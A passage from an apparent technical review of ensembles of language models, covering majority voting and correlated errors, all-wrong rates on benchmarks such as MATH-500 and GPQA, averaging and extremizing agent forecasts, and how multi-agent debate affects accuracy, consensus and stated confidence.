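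*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) also found that a majority vote was less accurate than the best model. It tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

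Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. Unequal ability must also be part of the explanation, because the weaker models could outvote the strongest. The models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%, and the vote still did nearly ten points better than that average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75^15 ≈ 98.7% of the questions. Real guesses are less varied, but some of the lone right answers may well have been luck.

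### Two trios with the same correlations

Another way to measure dependence is to count how often every model is wrong on the same question. This all-wrong rate limits the accuracy of any system that chooses among the models' answers, whether by voting, by sending each question to one model or by consulting a stronger model when a cheaper one is unsure. If all the models are wrong on 5% of questions, no such system can be right on more than 95%.

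Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine this rate for three or more models. The proof uses an example like the following, with two trios of models that each answer four questions:

| Question | First trio | Second trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all right | all wrong |
| 2 | only A right | only A wrong |
| 3 | only B right | only B wrong |
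| 4 | only C right | only C wrong |
| Majority right | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All wrong | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In both trios, every model gets two of the four questions wrong, and any two models are both wrong on exactly one. Independent errors would overlap equally often (1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4), so every pairwise correlation is 0 and the formula counts each trio as three full votes. But the majority is right 25% of the time in the first trio and 75% in the second. In the first trio, at least one model is right on every question, so a perfect selector could answer all four correctly, while voting does much worse than the 50% expected from choosing a model at random.

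### Joint failures in mathematics

Chen measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Chen compared this with a standard prediction from pairwise data. The method assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and fails when the score is too low. It also assumes that different models' scores share a common component, which makes them correlated. When fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, it predicts an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. Allowing a separate correlation for every pair raises the prediction to 2.3%.

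The prediction depends heavily on which correlation is used. The hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.78, and the records of right and wrong answers had 0.53. With 0.78, the observed rate is about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Using 0.53 would wrongly predict a rate of 0.16%, and the observed rate would appear to be 32 times the prediction. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis and corrected it.

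One explanation is that a small share of questions defeats every model. If that share is c, and each model otherwise fails independently with probability a, the all-wrong rate for m models is:

c + (1 − c) × a^m

With c = 5% and a = 20%, the chance that all the models fail together is 8.8% for two models and 5.8% for three, and it never falls below 5%, whereas in the hidden-score model it approaches zero as more models join. Chen's data fit the first pattern better. The hidden-score model's prediction was accurate for pairs of models, but the gap between it and the data widened steadily as the pool grew.

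Problems with the test could produce the same pattern. If the answer key is wrong, or the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its format, all the models appear to fail together. The best model solved only 83.6% of these problems, although leading reasoning models had nearly mastered the set by 2025. Chen excluded dedicated reasoning versions and limited the length of answers, so current models may be able to solve some of the 17 problems without these restrictions.

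### How lucky guesses hide joint failure

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the all-wrong rate depended on the format. In multiple choice, 52 models answered 130 questions, and no question was missed by every model. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models for free responses. Of the 79 questions that all 18 answered, ten (12.7%) were missed by every model. None of those 79 had been missed by every model in multiple choice.

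| Test | Models | Questions | All wrong | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard, harder competition problems | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (0–3%) |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

The main reason is probably lucky guesses. If 18 models all lack the answer and guess independently among four options, the chance that they are all wrong is 0.75^18, or about 0.6%. Nearly every joint failure would then look like a question that at least one model can answer. In free response, a blind guess is almost never right, so the results show the joint failure.

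The models' accuracy fits this explanation. On the questions and models common to both formats, accuracy averaged 66% in multiple choice and 51% in free response. A model that knew 51% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest would score about 63% in multiple choice, so guessing could account for most of the difference. The options can also help in legitimate ways, for example by letting a model check each one against the question.

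The 12.7% figure is uncertain. Part of the rise could come from using fewer models, since a smaller pool has fewer chances to include a right answer. The rate depends even more on the grading. Five AI judges marked the free responses by majority vote, and they may share errors. The all-wrong rate fell to 3.8% when one judge's approval was enough and rose to 24.1% when all five had to approve. The questions excluded for missing answers were harder, so the rate on the full set is probably higher.

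The models never all failed the same multiple-choice GPQA question, so the theoretical limit for choosing among them is 100%. The best single model scored 84.6%. But an ensemble gains little when only one model guesses right by luck, because it would have to recognise that answer among many wrong ones, and the vote count would usually favour a wrong one.

### Detecting shared error

Weighting the votes differently recovers little. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from patterns of agreement, without an answer key. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. A later section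 compares choosing models that fail differently with other ways of varying the members.

If the shared errors can't be removed, it would help to know where they are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models each judge whether a claim is true. A false agreement occurs when both accept a false claim. With only two models, the error rates and the correlation do determine how often this happens:

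false agreement = p_1 p_2 + r × √(p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2))

Here p_1 and p_2 are the rates at which the two models accept false claims. If these rates are 10% and 5%, both models would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 2.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. This shared error rate cannot exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model. More accurate models can therefore share fewer errors even if their correlation stays the same.

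The formula requires labelled claims, but Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't. It pairs each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one, even if nobody knows which it is. The rate of false agreement must be at least as high as the rate of these double acceptances.

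The check misses consistent errors. If two models both accept "larger" and reject "smaller" when "smaller" is correct, neither contradicts itself, and the check can't distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth. In tests with 15 open models, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. The check also depends on well-made pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, accepting both is correct, and the guarantee fails.

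To find the remaining shared errors, Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the two models' internal states. It ranked the claims that both models accepted according to how likely they were to be false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset but only about 0.65 on other datasets, and in some cases it did worse than chance.

This classifier worked as well with one model's internal state as with both models'. Classifiers trained only to tell true claims from false ones did better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the same dataset. In these tests, the best way to find shared errors was therefore to read the individual models more accurately.

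Another option is to measure how close each claim was to the threshold at which these true-or-false classifiers would have rejected it. This needs no examples of shared errors, though the classifiers need labelled claims for training. Its AUROC was 0.71 with one type of classifier and 0.77 with the other. With the first type, 23% of the tenth of claims closest to the threshold were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. A reviewer could check the claims on which the models disagree, then those on which they agree, starting with the ones closest to the threshold. The method requires access to the models' internal states, which most commercial services don't provide.

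## Averaged probabilities from repeated forecasting agents

A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June. An ensemble can average these probabilities, whereas a panel of judges counts votes for labels. Researchers can later check how good the average was against what happened.

Philipp Schoenegger and co-authors published an early test, the "silicon crowd" study, in 2024. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, the study combined forecasts from twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and compared them with those of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the median of the twelve models was about as accurate as the human crowd. With only 31 questions, the comparison is imprecise. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting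 platform Metaculus, reports that critics have questioned whether the study excluded information from after the forecast date.

### Ten agents and a supervisor

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that makes many forecasts with a single model, usually OpenAI's o3:

1. Ten agents work on the question separately. Each one searches the news, decides from the results what to search for next, and gives a probability with its reasoning.
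2. A supervisor agent reads the reasoning of all ten, identifies where they disagree and runs its own searches to settle those points. It might look up how often similar events have happened, for example.
3. The supervisor gives a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is an improvement. If its confidence is high, the new forecast replaces the mean of the ten. Otherwise, the system keeps the mean.
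4. A fixed formula moves the result away from 50%.

The agents share a model, but their searches can turn up different evidence. In Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), five runs of a similar system estimated the chance that the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four runs averaged about 64%. The fifth found that the site used static map images, which take years to update, and gave 28%. The name did not appear in time, so the mean of 57% was less accurate than the fifth run's estimate but more accurate than the average of the other four.

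### Averaging and the Brier score

On any question, the Brier score of the average forecast is at least as good as the average of the individual forecasts' scores. This follows because squared error is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve.

Suppose two agents forecast probabilities of 60% and 80% for an event. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the agents' squared errors average 0.50, and the average forecast has a squared error of 0.49. In both cases, the average forecast's squared error is 0.01 lower than the agents' average.

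Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the exact relation for n forecasts p_k with average p̄ and outcome y:

(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ_k (p_k − y)² − (1/n) Σ_k (p_k − p̄)²

The relation follows from writing each p_k − y as (p_k − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring, and averaging over the members. The cross terms add up to zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The last term in the relation is the variance of the forecasts, so the squared error of the average forecast is lower than the members' mean squared error by exactly that variance. The average forecast may still do worse than the best member.

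It also explains why the benefit levels off. If the forecasts are independent draws from the same agent, with an average variance of σ² on each question, then:

expected Brier score of the mean of n forecasts = L + σ²/n

L is the score that the mean of an unlimited number of forecasts would get. The formula has the same form as the one for Fermi estimates. Averaging five forecasts gives 80% of the possible improvement, averaging ten gives 90% and averaging fifteen gives 93%.

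Alur and colleagues found this pattern on 1,610 questions based on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. They made 50 forecasts per question and drew ensembles of different sizes from those forecasts. The Brier score fell sharply as the ensemble grew from one forecast to five, and only a little more by fifteen.

### Scores and their baselines

The scores below come from a different test, which used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

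| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast, in the test of averaging | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| One forecast, in the test of supervisors | 0.1199 |
| Supervisor that picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor that combines the ten without searching | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |
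| Median of superforecasters | 0.1110 |

Averaging ten forecasts improved the score by 0.0042, or about 4%. By the formula above, this implies that σ² is about 0.0047, so forecasts for the same question typically differed from their long-run average by about 7 percentage points. Adding more agents without limit would lower the score only to about 0.1135. The remaining 0.1135 comes from errors the agents share and from the uncertainty of the events.

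The table's two baselines for a single forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199, should measure the same thing. They may differ only because different forecasts were drawn, but the 0.0017 difference is slightly larger than the 0.0015 by which the searching supervisor beat the mean of ten, so the benefit of the supervisor is uncertain. The two supervisors that didn't search did worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues saw the models give too much weight to outliers in their reasoning. Murphy tried a similar searching supervisor on other ForecastBench questions, without showing it the agents' probabilities, and in preliminary tests it also did worse than the mean.

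Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 both for the corrected mean of ten and for the complete system, which includes the supervisor. If both figures are right, the supervisor did not measurably improve the result once the correction was applied. The correction improved the mean's score by 0.0064, more than averaging did.

The complete system's lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The questions also concerned past events, and Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. In a version without the supervisor or the correction, removing the responses that a checking program flagged changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of claims that AI matches superforecasters, because professional forecasters scored higher than the best bots in all four of Metaculus's live quarterly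 comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

### Why an average can be underconfident

An average can have a good Brier score and still be badly calibrated, even if every member is calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, and another always correctly says 0% or 100%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, so it is always 25 points too cautious. Its Brier score is still 0.0625, half the members' average of 0.125. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, notes that average probabilities become more underconfident as the forecasters become more diverse.

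The same thing happens when forecasters have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose an event has even odds before anyone looks at the evidence, and two calibrated forecasters both say 70%. Each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by both factors:

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which is a probability of 49/58 ≈ 84%

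If two forecasters each give 70% after reading the same article, the second adds no information and the combined forecast should still be 70%. Averaging gives 70% whether or not their evidence overlaps. The two probabilities alone don't show how much it overlaps, and multiplying the odds when it does makes the result overconfident.

### Moving the average away from 50%

Forecasters call the usual remedy extremizing. It multiplies the log odds of the average by a constant a greater than 1:

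ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) = a × ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3 ≈ 1.73. For an average of 0.70, the log odds are ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.81. An average of 0.30 becomes 0.19, and 0.50 stays the same.

This is a special case of Platt scaling, a form of recalibration that normally learns the multiplier, and often a shift as well, from questions with known outcomes. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting the constant to their own test. The fixed constant gave a Brier score of 0.1076, nearly as good as the 0.1071 from a correction fitted to other questions in the same benchmark and better than the 0.1104 from one fitted to a different benchmark.

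If n forecasters start from even odds, have independent evidence and all forecast 70%, their log odds add up, so the right multiplier for the log odds of 70% is n. For ten such forecasters, the combined probability would be above 99.9%. Using a multiplier of 1.73 amounts to assuming that the ten agents have fewer than two independent pieces of evidence between them.

Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two. The formula can also move forecasts in the wrong direction when the base rate isn't 50%. Suppose an event normally happens 20% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Each has found evidence that makes the event more likely, and together their evidence supports about 42%, but the formula would lower their average to 19%.

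### Pooled evidence or cautious agents

The correction may have worked because the agents found different evidence, which makes their average underconfident, or because each agent was already too cautious.

Alur and colleagues favour the second explanation and suspect that models learn to hedge from training on human feedback. In one example, an agent estimated the chance that a 14-year-old swimming record would stand for another month. It calculated a better than 99% chance that the record would survive any given week, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. The record survived the month. A few examples can't show how common such hedging is, and a small allowance for unknown risks is often sensible.

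A direct test would apply the correction to single forecasts. If it helps them as much as it helps the average, pooled evidence can't be the main reason it works. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same multiplier of √3 to single forecasts from a news-searching agent based on GPT-5.1, using 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They describe the uncorrected forecasts as an ensemble mean in their appendix, but 0.1517 is the score of a single forecast, and the mean of ten scored 0.1417.

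This result counts against the idea that language models in general hedge too much. It doesn't show why the correction worked for the AIA Forecaster, which used an older model and different questions. The prompt for GPT-5.1 also asked for a well-calibrated forecast and warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence.

Random noise may explain part of the difference. Suppose the evidence on a set of questions supports 70%, but an agent randomly forecasts either 50% or 90%. The events happen 70% of the time whichever it forecasts, so its 90% forecasts are overconfident, and the correction would raise them to 98%. The average of many forecasts would be close to 70%. Noise can therefore make single forecasts overconfident even when their average is calibrated or underconfident. The GPT-5.1 forecasts seem to have been noisier. Averaging ten of them improved the score by 6.6%, which implies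 a typical deviation of about 11 points, compared with 7 for the AIA agents.

The correction still needs to be tested on both single forecasts and their average, with the same model and questions. Information about the agents' sources would also help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that studies of several agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps.

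Other results are also mixed. Murphy found no clear overall benefit from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but small gains with Kimi K2.5. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But a fitted correction can move forecasts towards 50% as well as away from it, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the bots were too cautious. Fitting the correction to recent outcomes for the system that will use it is safest, because a multiplier that helped one model can make another's forecasts worse.

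### What averaging leaves behind

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether forecasts for related questions were consistent, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The total was typically off by about 22 points with single forecasts and about 11 with averages of ten, so much of the inconsistency was random noise.

Averaging helped much less when a question had several possible outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen. The probabilities of these outcomes should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by 47 percentage points with single forecasts and still by 42 with averages of ten. The runs must have shared most of that error.

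Using the agents' reasoning may recover more information than averaging their probabilities. Yuan and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to read ten forecasts for the same question, with their reasoning, and revise one of them. The revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1382, compared with 0.1417 for the mean. Their main method, which reads forecasts for related questions instead, scored 0.1375, but its lead over the mean was not statistically significant. The trained models also had an advantage because they learned from past outcomes, which the mean did not use.

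The spread between runs was less useful. Murphy tested a rule that moved the average of five runs towards 50% when they disagreed. When the strength of this adjustment was tuned on 400 questions, the best value was zero, so disagreement did not help identify overconfident averages, at least with this rule.

Forecasts can improve as runs disagree less. When Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro keep a structured summary of the evidence and update its probability after every search, the typical spread between runs on prediction-market questions fell from 9.4 points to 3.0, and accuracy improved. Averaging has less noise to remove when individual runs are more consistent.

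### Forecasts from different models

Averaging different models also gains little if they give similar probabilities. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 football matches, and their probabilities for a home win, draw or away win had an average correlation of 0.943. The models' Brier scores, summed over the three outcomes, ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. Averaging their forecasts gave a score only 0.0047 better than the models' mean score, an improvement of about 1%.

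Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 Metaculus questions, the best combination was two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was the third most accurate model by itself but the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The best combination without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where constant forecasts of 50% earn 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points. These differences are uncertain, since Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same questions and gave no margins of error.

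Peng and colleagues ran a larger test with 70 forecasters, arranged in 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same ForecastBench questions. Within each group, they combined pairs of models that were individually weaker than the best one. The results for all 1,121 pairs were:

| Method | At least as good as both members | At least as good as the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 66% | 6% |
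| Weighted sum, with weights learned from other outcomes | 96% | 28% |

Learned weights did much better, partly because they don't have to add up to one, so they can correct forecasts that are generally too high or too low as well as favour the stronger model. The weighted pairs' calibration error was no higher than that of the group's best model in 69% of cases. The random split could put parts of one question in both the training and test data, so the learned weights may look better here than they would on new questions.

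In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one weighted pair matched or beat the best model. Peng and colleagues identified these pairs from their test scores, which makes the result less impressive. Allowing three, four or five members raised the number of successful groups to at most 12.

A forecaster that is weaker overall can still improve a combined forecast if it has different information. Alur and colleagues combined the AIA Forecaster, which had a Brier score of 0.126 on 1,610 market questions, with the market price, which scored 0.111. Giving the AI about a third of the weight lowered the score to 0.106. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the AI scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097, and combining them gave 0.079, which was no better than the AI alone.

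## Agents that debate before they vote

The forecasting agents in the previous section worked separately, and only a supervisor, which could also gather new evidence, read their reasoning. In a debate, the members read one another's answers and can change their own. Yilun Du and co-authors proposed the standard procedure in 2023:

1. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer the same question separately.
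2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, along with its own, and answers again.
3. The agents repeat step 2, usually for two to five rounds.
4. The most common final answer wins.

Agents that answer varied questions, like those described earlier, bring something new to an exchange, but in a standard debate every agent has the same question and usually the same information. Debate also removes the one kind of independence that repeated samples have, because each agent's answer goes into the others' next prompts. If three agents vote unanimously at the end, they may have reached the answer separately, or two of them may have copied the third.

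### One round of debate, worked through

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, the agent adds 1 to the matching count for every answer it reads, including its own. This is an exact Bayesian update if the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities.

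Suppose an agent's counts add up to A, its belief in the right answer is p, and it reads N answers that are each right with probability p. Then:

expected new belief = (pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can move the belief up or down, but the average over many debates stays the same.

Take three agents that each start with counts of 3 and 2 and read all three answers:

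| Right answers in the first round | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%. The majority is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after it. But even in this idealised model, debate raises the chance that all three agents agree from 28.0% to 31.4% and lowers the accuracy of unanimous answers from 77% to 75%.

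The theorem requires that the peers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as the agent. This holds for identical agents that all read one another. An agent with better-informed peers should improve, though the same exchange may make those peers worse. The theorem also makes the more questionable assumption that agents only count answers, so a sound argument has no more influence than a flawed one. The main reason to expect debate to help is that sound arguments should be more persuasive, and the theorem leaves this out.

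Choi and colleagues therefore also tested real debates, with five agents and seven question sets. These are the average accuracies when every agent reads all the others:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

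For both models, the first vote beat every version of the debate. Qwen's average depends heavily on simple arithmetic, where the first vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after three rounds only 67%. Without arithmetic, the first vote and the vote after two rounds both average about 73%. The 67% is also below a single agent's 81%, so debate probably made individual agents worse at arithmetic, which a martingale doesn't predict.

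Debate helped in some cases. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 82.4% to 84.2%. Making agents keep any answer that matched the majority raised the two-round average for Qwen to about 76%, still slightly below the vote without debate.

### Conditions under which debate helps

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate can beat the first vote. In their model, an agent has to work out the right way to interpret a question, and its peers' responses are evidence about this. They assume that:

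- the right interpretation makes both the question and the right answer more likely than any other interpretation does
- every agent gives every interpretation some chance of being right
- once the interpretation is fixed, the agents' responses are independent
- at least one agent starts with a response that favours the right interpretation

The last two assumptions are the hardest to rely on. One good response may not be enough, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from all the responses. If one response favours the right interpretation by 3 to 1 and two others favour the same wrong one by 3 to 1, all three together favour the wrong one by 3 to 1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar model and concludes that debate can entrench shared misconceptions when the responses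 are correlated.

In the experiments, seven agents debated for up to ten rounds. Debate was more accurate than the first vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and question set, and less accurate in six. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six of its sets, for example from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, a test of judging AI replies. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on a set of reasoning problems. Many of the differences are within the margins of error. The debates could also use about ten times as many responses as the votes.

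Giving confident answers more weight can also break the martingale. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right. In the example with three agents, if right answers add two counts and wrong ones add one, the expected belief rises from 60% to 66% in one round. If these counts are swapped, it falls to 53%.

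Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take the confidence of others into account. They also made the starting answers more diverse by sampling ten and choosing five that included as many distinct answers as possible. With this selection, at least one agent started with the right answer in 91% of debates for Qwen, up from 79%, and in 90% for Llama, up from 74%.

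With both changes, debate beat an ordinary majority vote on every question set. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.1% for Qwen and from 29.0% to 35.2% for Llama. Some of the gain may come from the training and the additional responses, since models trained to combine answers without stating confidence scored 35.3% and 35.0%. In untrained debates, diversity and improvement were only very weakly correlated, at 0.07 and 0.02.

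Choosing diverse answers distorts the first vote as a confidence score. If seven of ten samples give one answer and the other three all differ, the chosen five contain the common answer only twice. The selection lowers its vote share from 70% to 40%, so the system should record the vote share from the original ten.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, think the theories of Choi and Hu describe different situations. In their view, debate neither helps nor hurts among similar agents, but it helps when one agent has a good answer that the others can recognise. Their system starts with a single agent and consults others only if the token probabilities in its answer indicate uncertainty. This saves computation, but the system accepts confident errors without consulting other agents.

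### What a consensus is worth

Debate can sharply increase agreement while barely changing accuracy. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from different providers judge whether computer programs were correct. After voting separately, each model saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, and three rounds raised it to 99.3%. The majority verdict's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%.

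Unanimous errors rose from 8 to 22. By the third round, every remaining error was unanimous. Unanimous verdicts were then right 92.4% of the time, the same as verdicts overall, so unanimity no longer helped to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

Vote splits hadn't helped much to identify errors on these programs before the debate either. Shu points out that two thirds of the early errors had split votes, but so did 60% of all the programs. Unanimous verdicts were right 93% of the time and split ones 91%. These 291 programs were unusually easy, because Shu had to drop any program for which a judge gave an unreadable verdict. On all 600 programs, the first vote was more informative. Four-to-three majorities were right 65.3% of the time and the rest 85.5%. On the 291 programs, debate eliminated four-to-three votes by the second round.

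Shu also tested why the judges converged, using 280 programs and different versions of the second round:

| What the judges received | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First round, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with generic reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

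Most of the convergence happened without contact between the judges. Peers mainly affected which way judges changed their verdicts. In the full debate, 96% of the changes were towards the majority the judge had seen, and with random verdicts 90% still were.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that contact between agents mattered more. It compared debates among three copies of a small model with a control in which the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate made 94–99% of the groups unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. Shu's judges were different models giving yes-or-no verdicts, which may explain part of the difference.

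After three rounds, debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the first vote, depending on the model, and the smallest gain was within the margin of error. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control. On the initially disputed questions, the three debaters provided 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control.

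A debate can succeed and still leave few effective votes. If three agents pooled everything they knew and settled on the best answer, their final votes would count as one effective vote, and their agreement would be no stronger evidence than any one of those votes. In these debates, groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous chose the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

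The agents often switched answers before working through the arguments. When Batra and colleagues forced Qwen3.5-9B to answer immediately after reading its peers' responses, 65% of the answers that would change during debate had already changed to the final answer, compared with 22% in the control. But the peers' reasoning moved Qwen towards their answer about twice as much as the answer alone did.

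Debate can reduce agreement among agents. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round of standard debate increased the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset and from 5.6% to 14.2% on another. Requiring agents to support each claim with a stated ground reduced that share to 0.4% on both datasets.

### Stated confidence before and after debate

Agents can also say how confident they are, and discussion might make their stated confidence more realistic. Collaborative Calibration, a 2024 method, was an early attempt at this. In Wang and Zhang's tests, where it is called Collab, the ten-agent system was less well calibrated than five ordinary samples with stated confidence.

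Newer tests are no more encouraging. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured stated confidence in debates about whether evidence supported claims. The AUROC of this confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, but calibration remained poor. Answers with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, while those with 60–70% confidence were right 63% of the time. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence and at only 0.10 with correctness.

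*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared agents that debated with agents that corrected their own answers alone. On hard exam questions, Qwen's confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it worked alone, but only 1.4 points higher in debate. The difference also shrank for the other two models. In the worst case, Ministral reported 98% confidence on average in a debate about mathematics problems and got 14% of the answers right. A second attempt can improve confidence estimates even if the presence of peers reduces the benefit, so these results are consistent with the small rise in AUROC.

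It is therefore hard to meet Zhu and colleagues' condition that confidence tracks correctness without special training. They provided that training, but their main results are for accuracy, so these don't show whether the final agreement was well calibrated.

### Sets of possible answers

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often debates end in a wrong consensus. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B answered 4,158 ten-option exam questions in eight subjects, with one initial round and three rounds of debate. At the end, all three agreed on the right answer to 3,434 questions and on a wrong answer to 586, so 14.6% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

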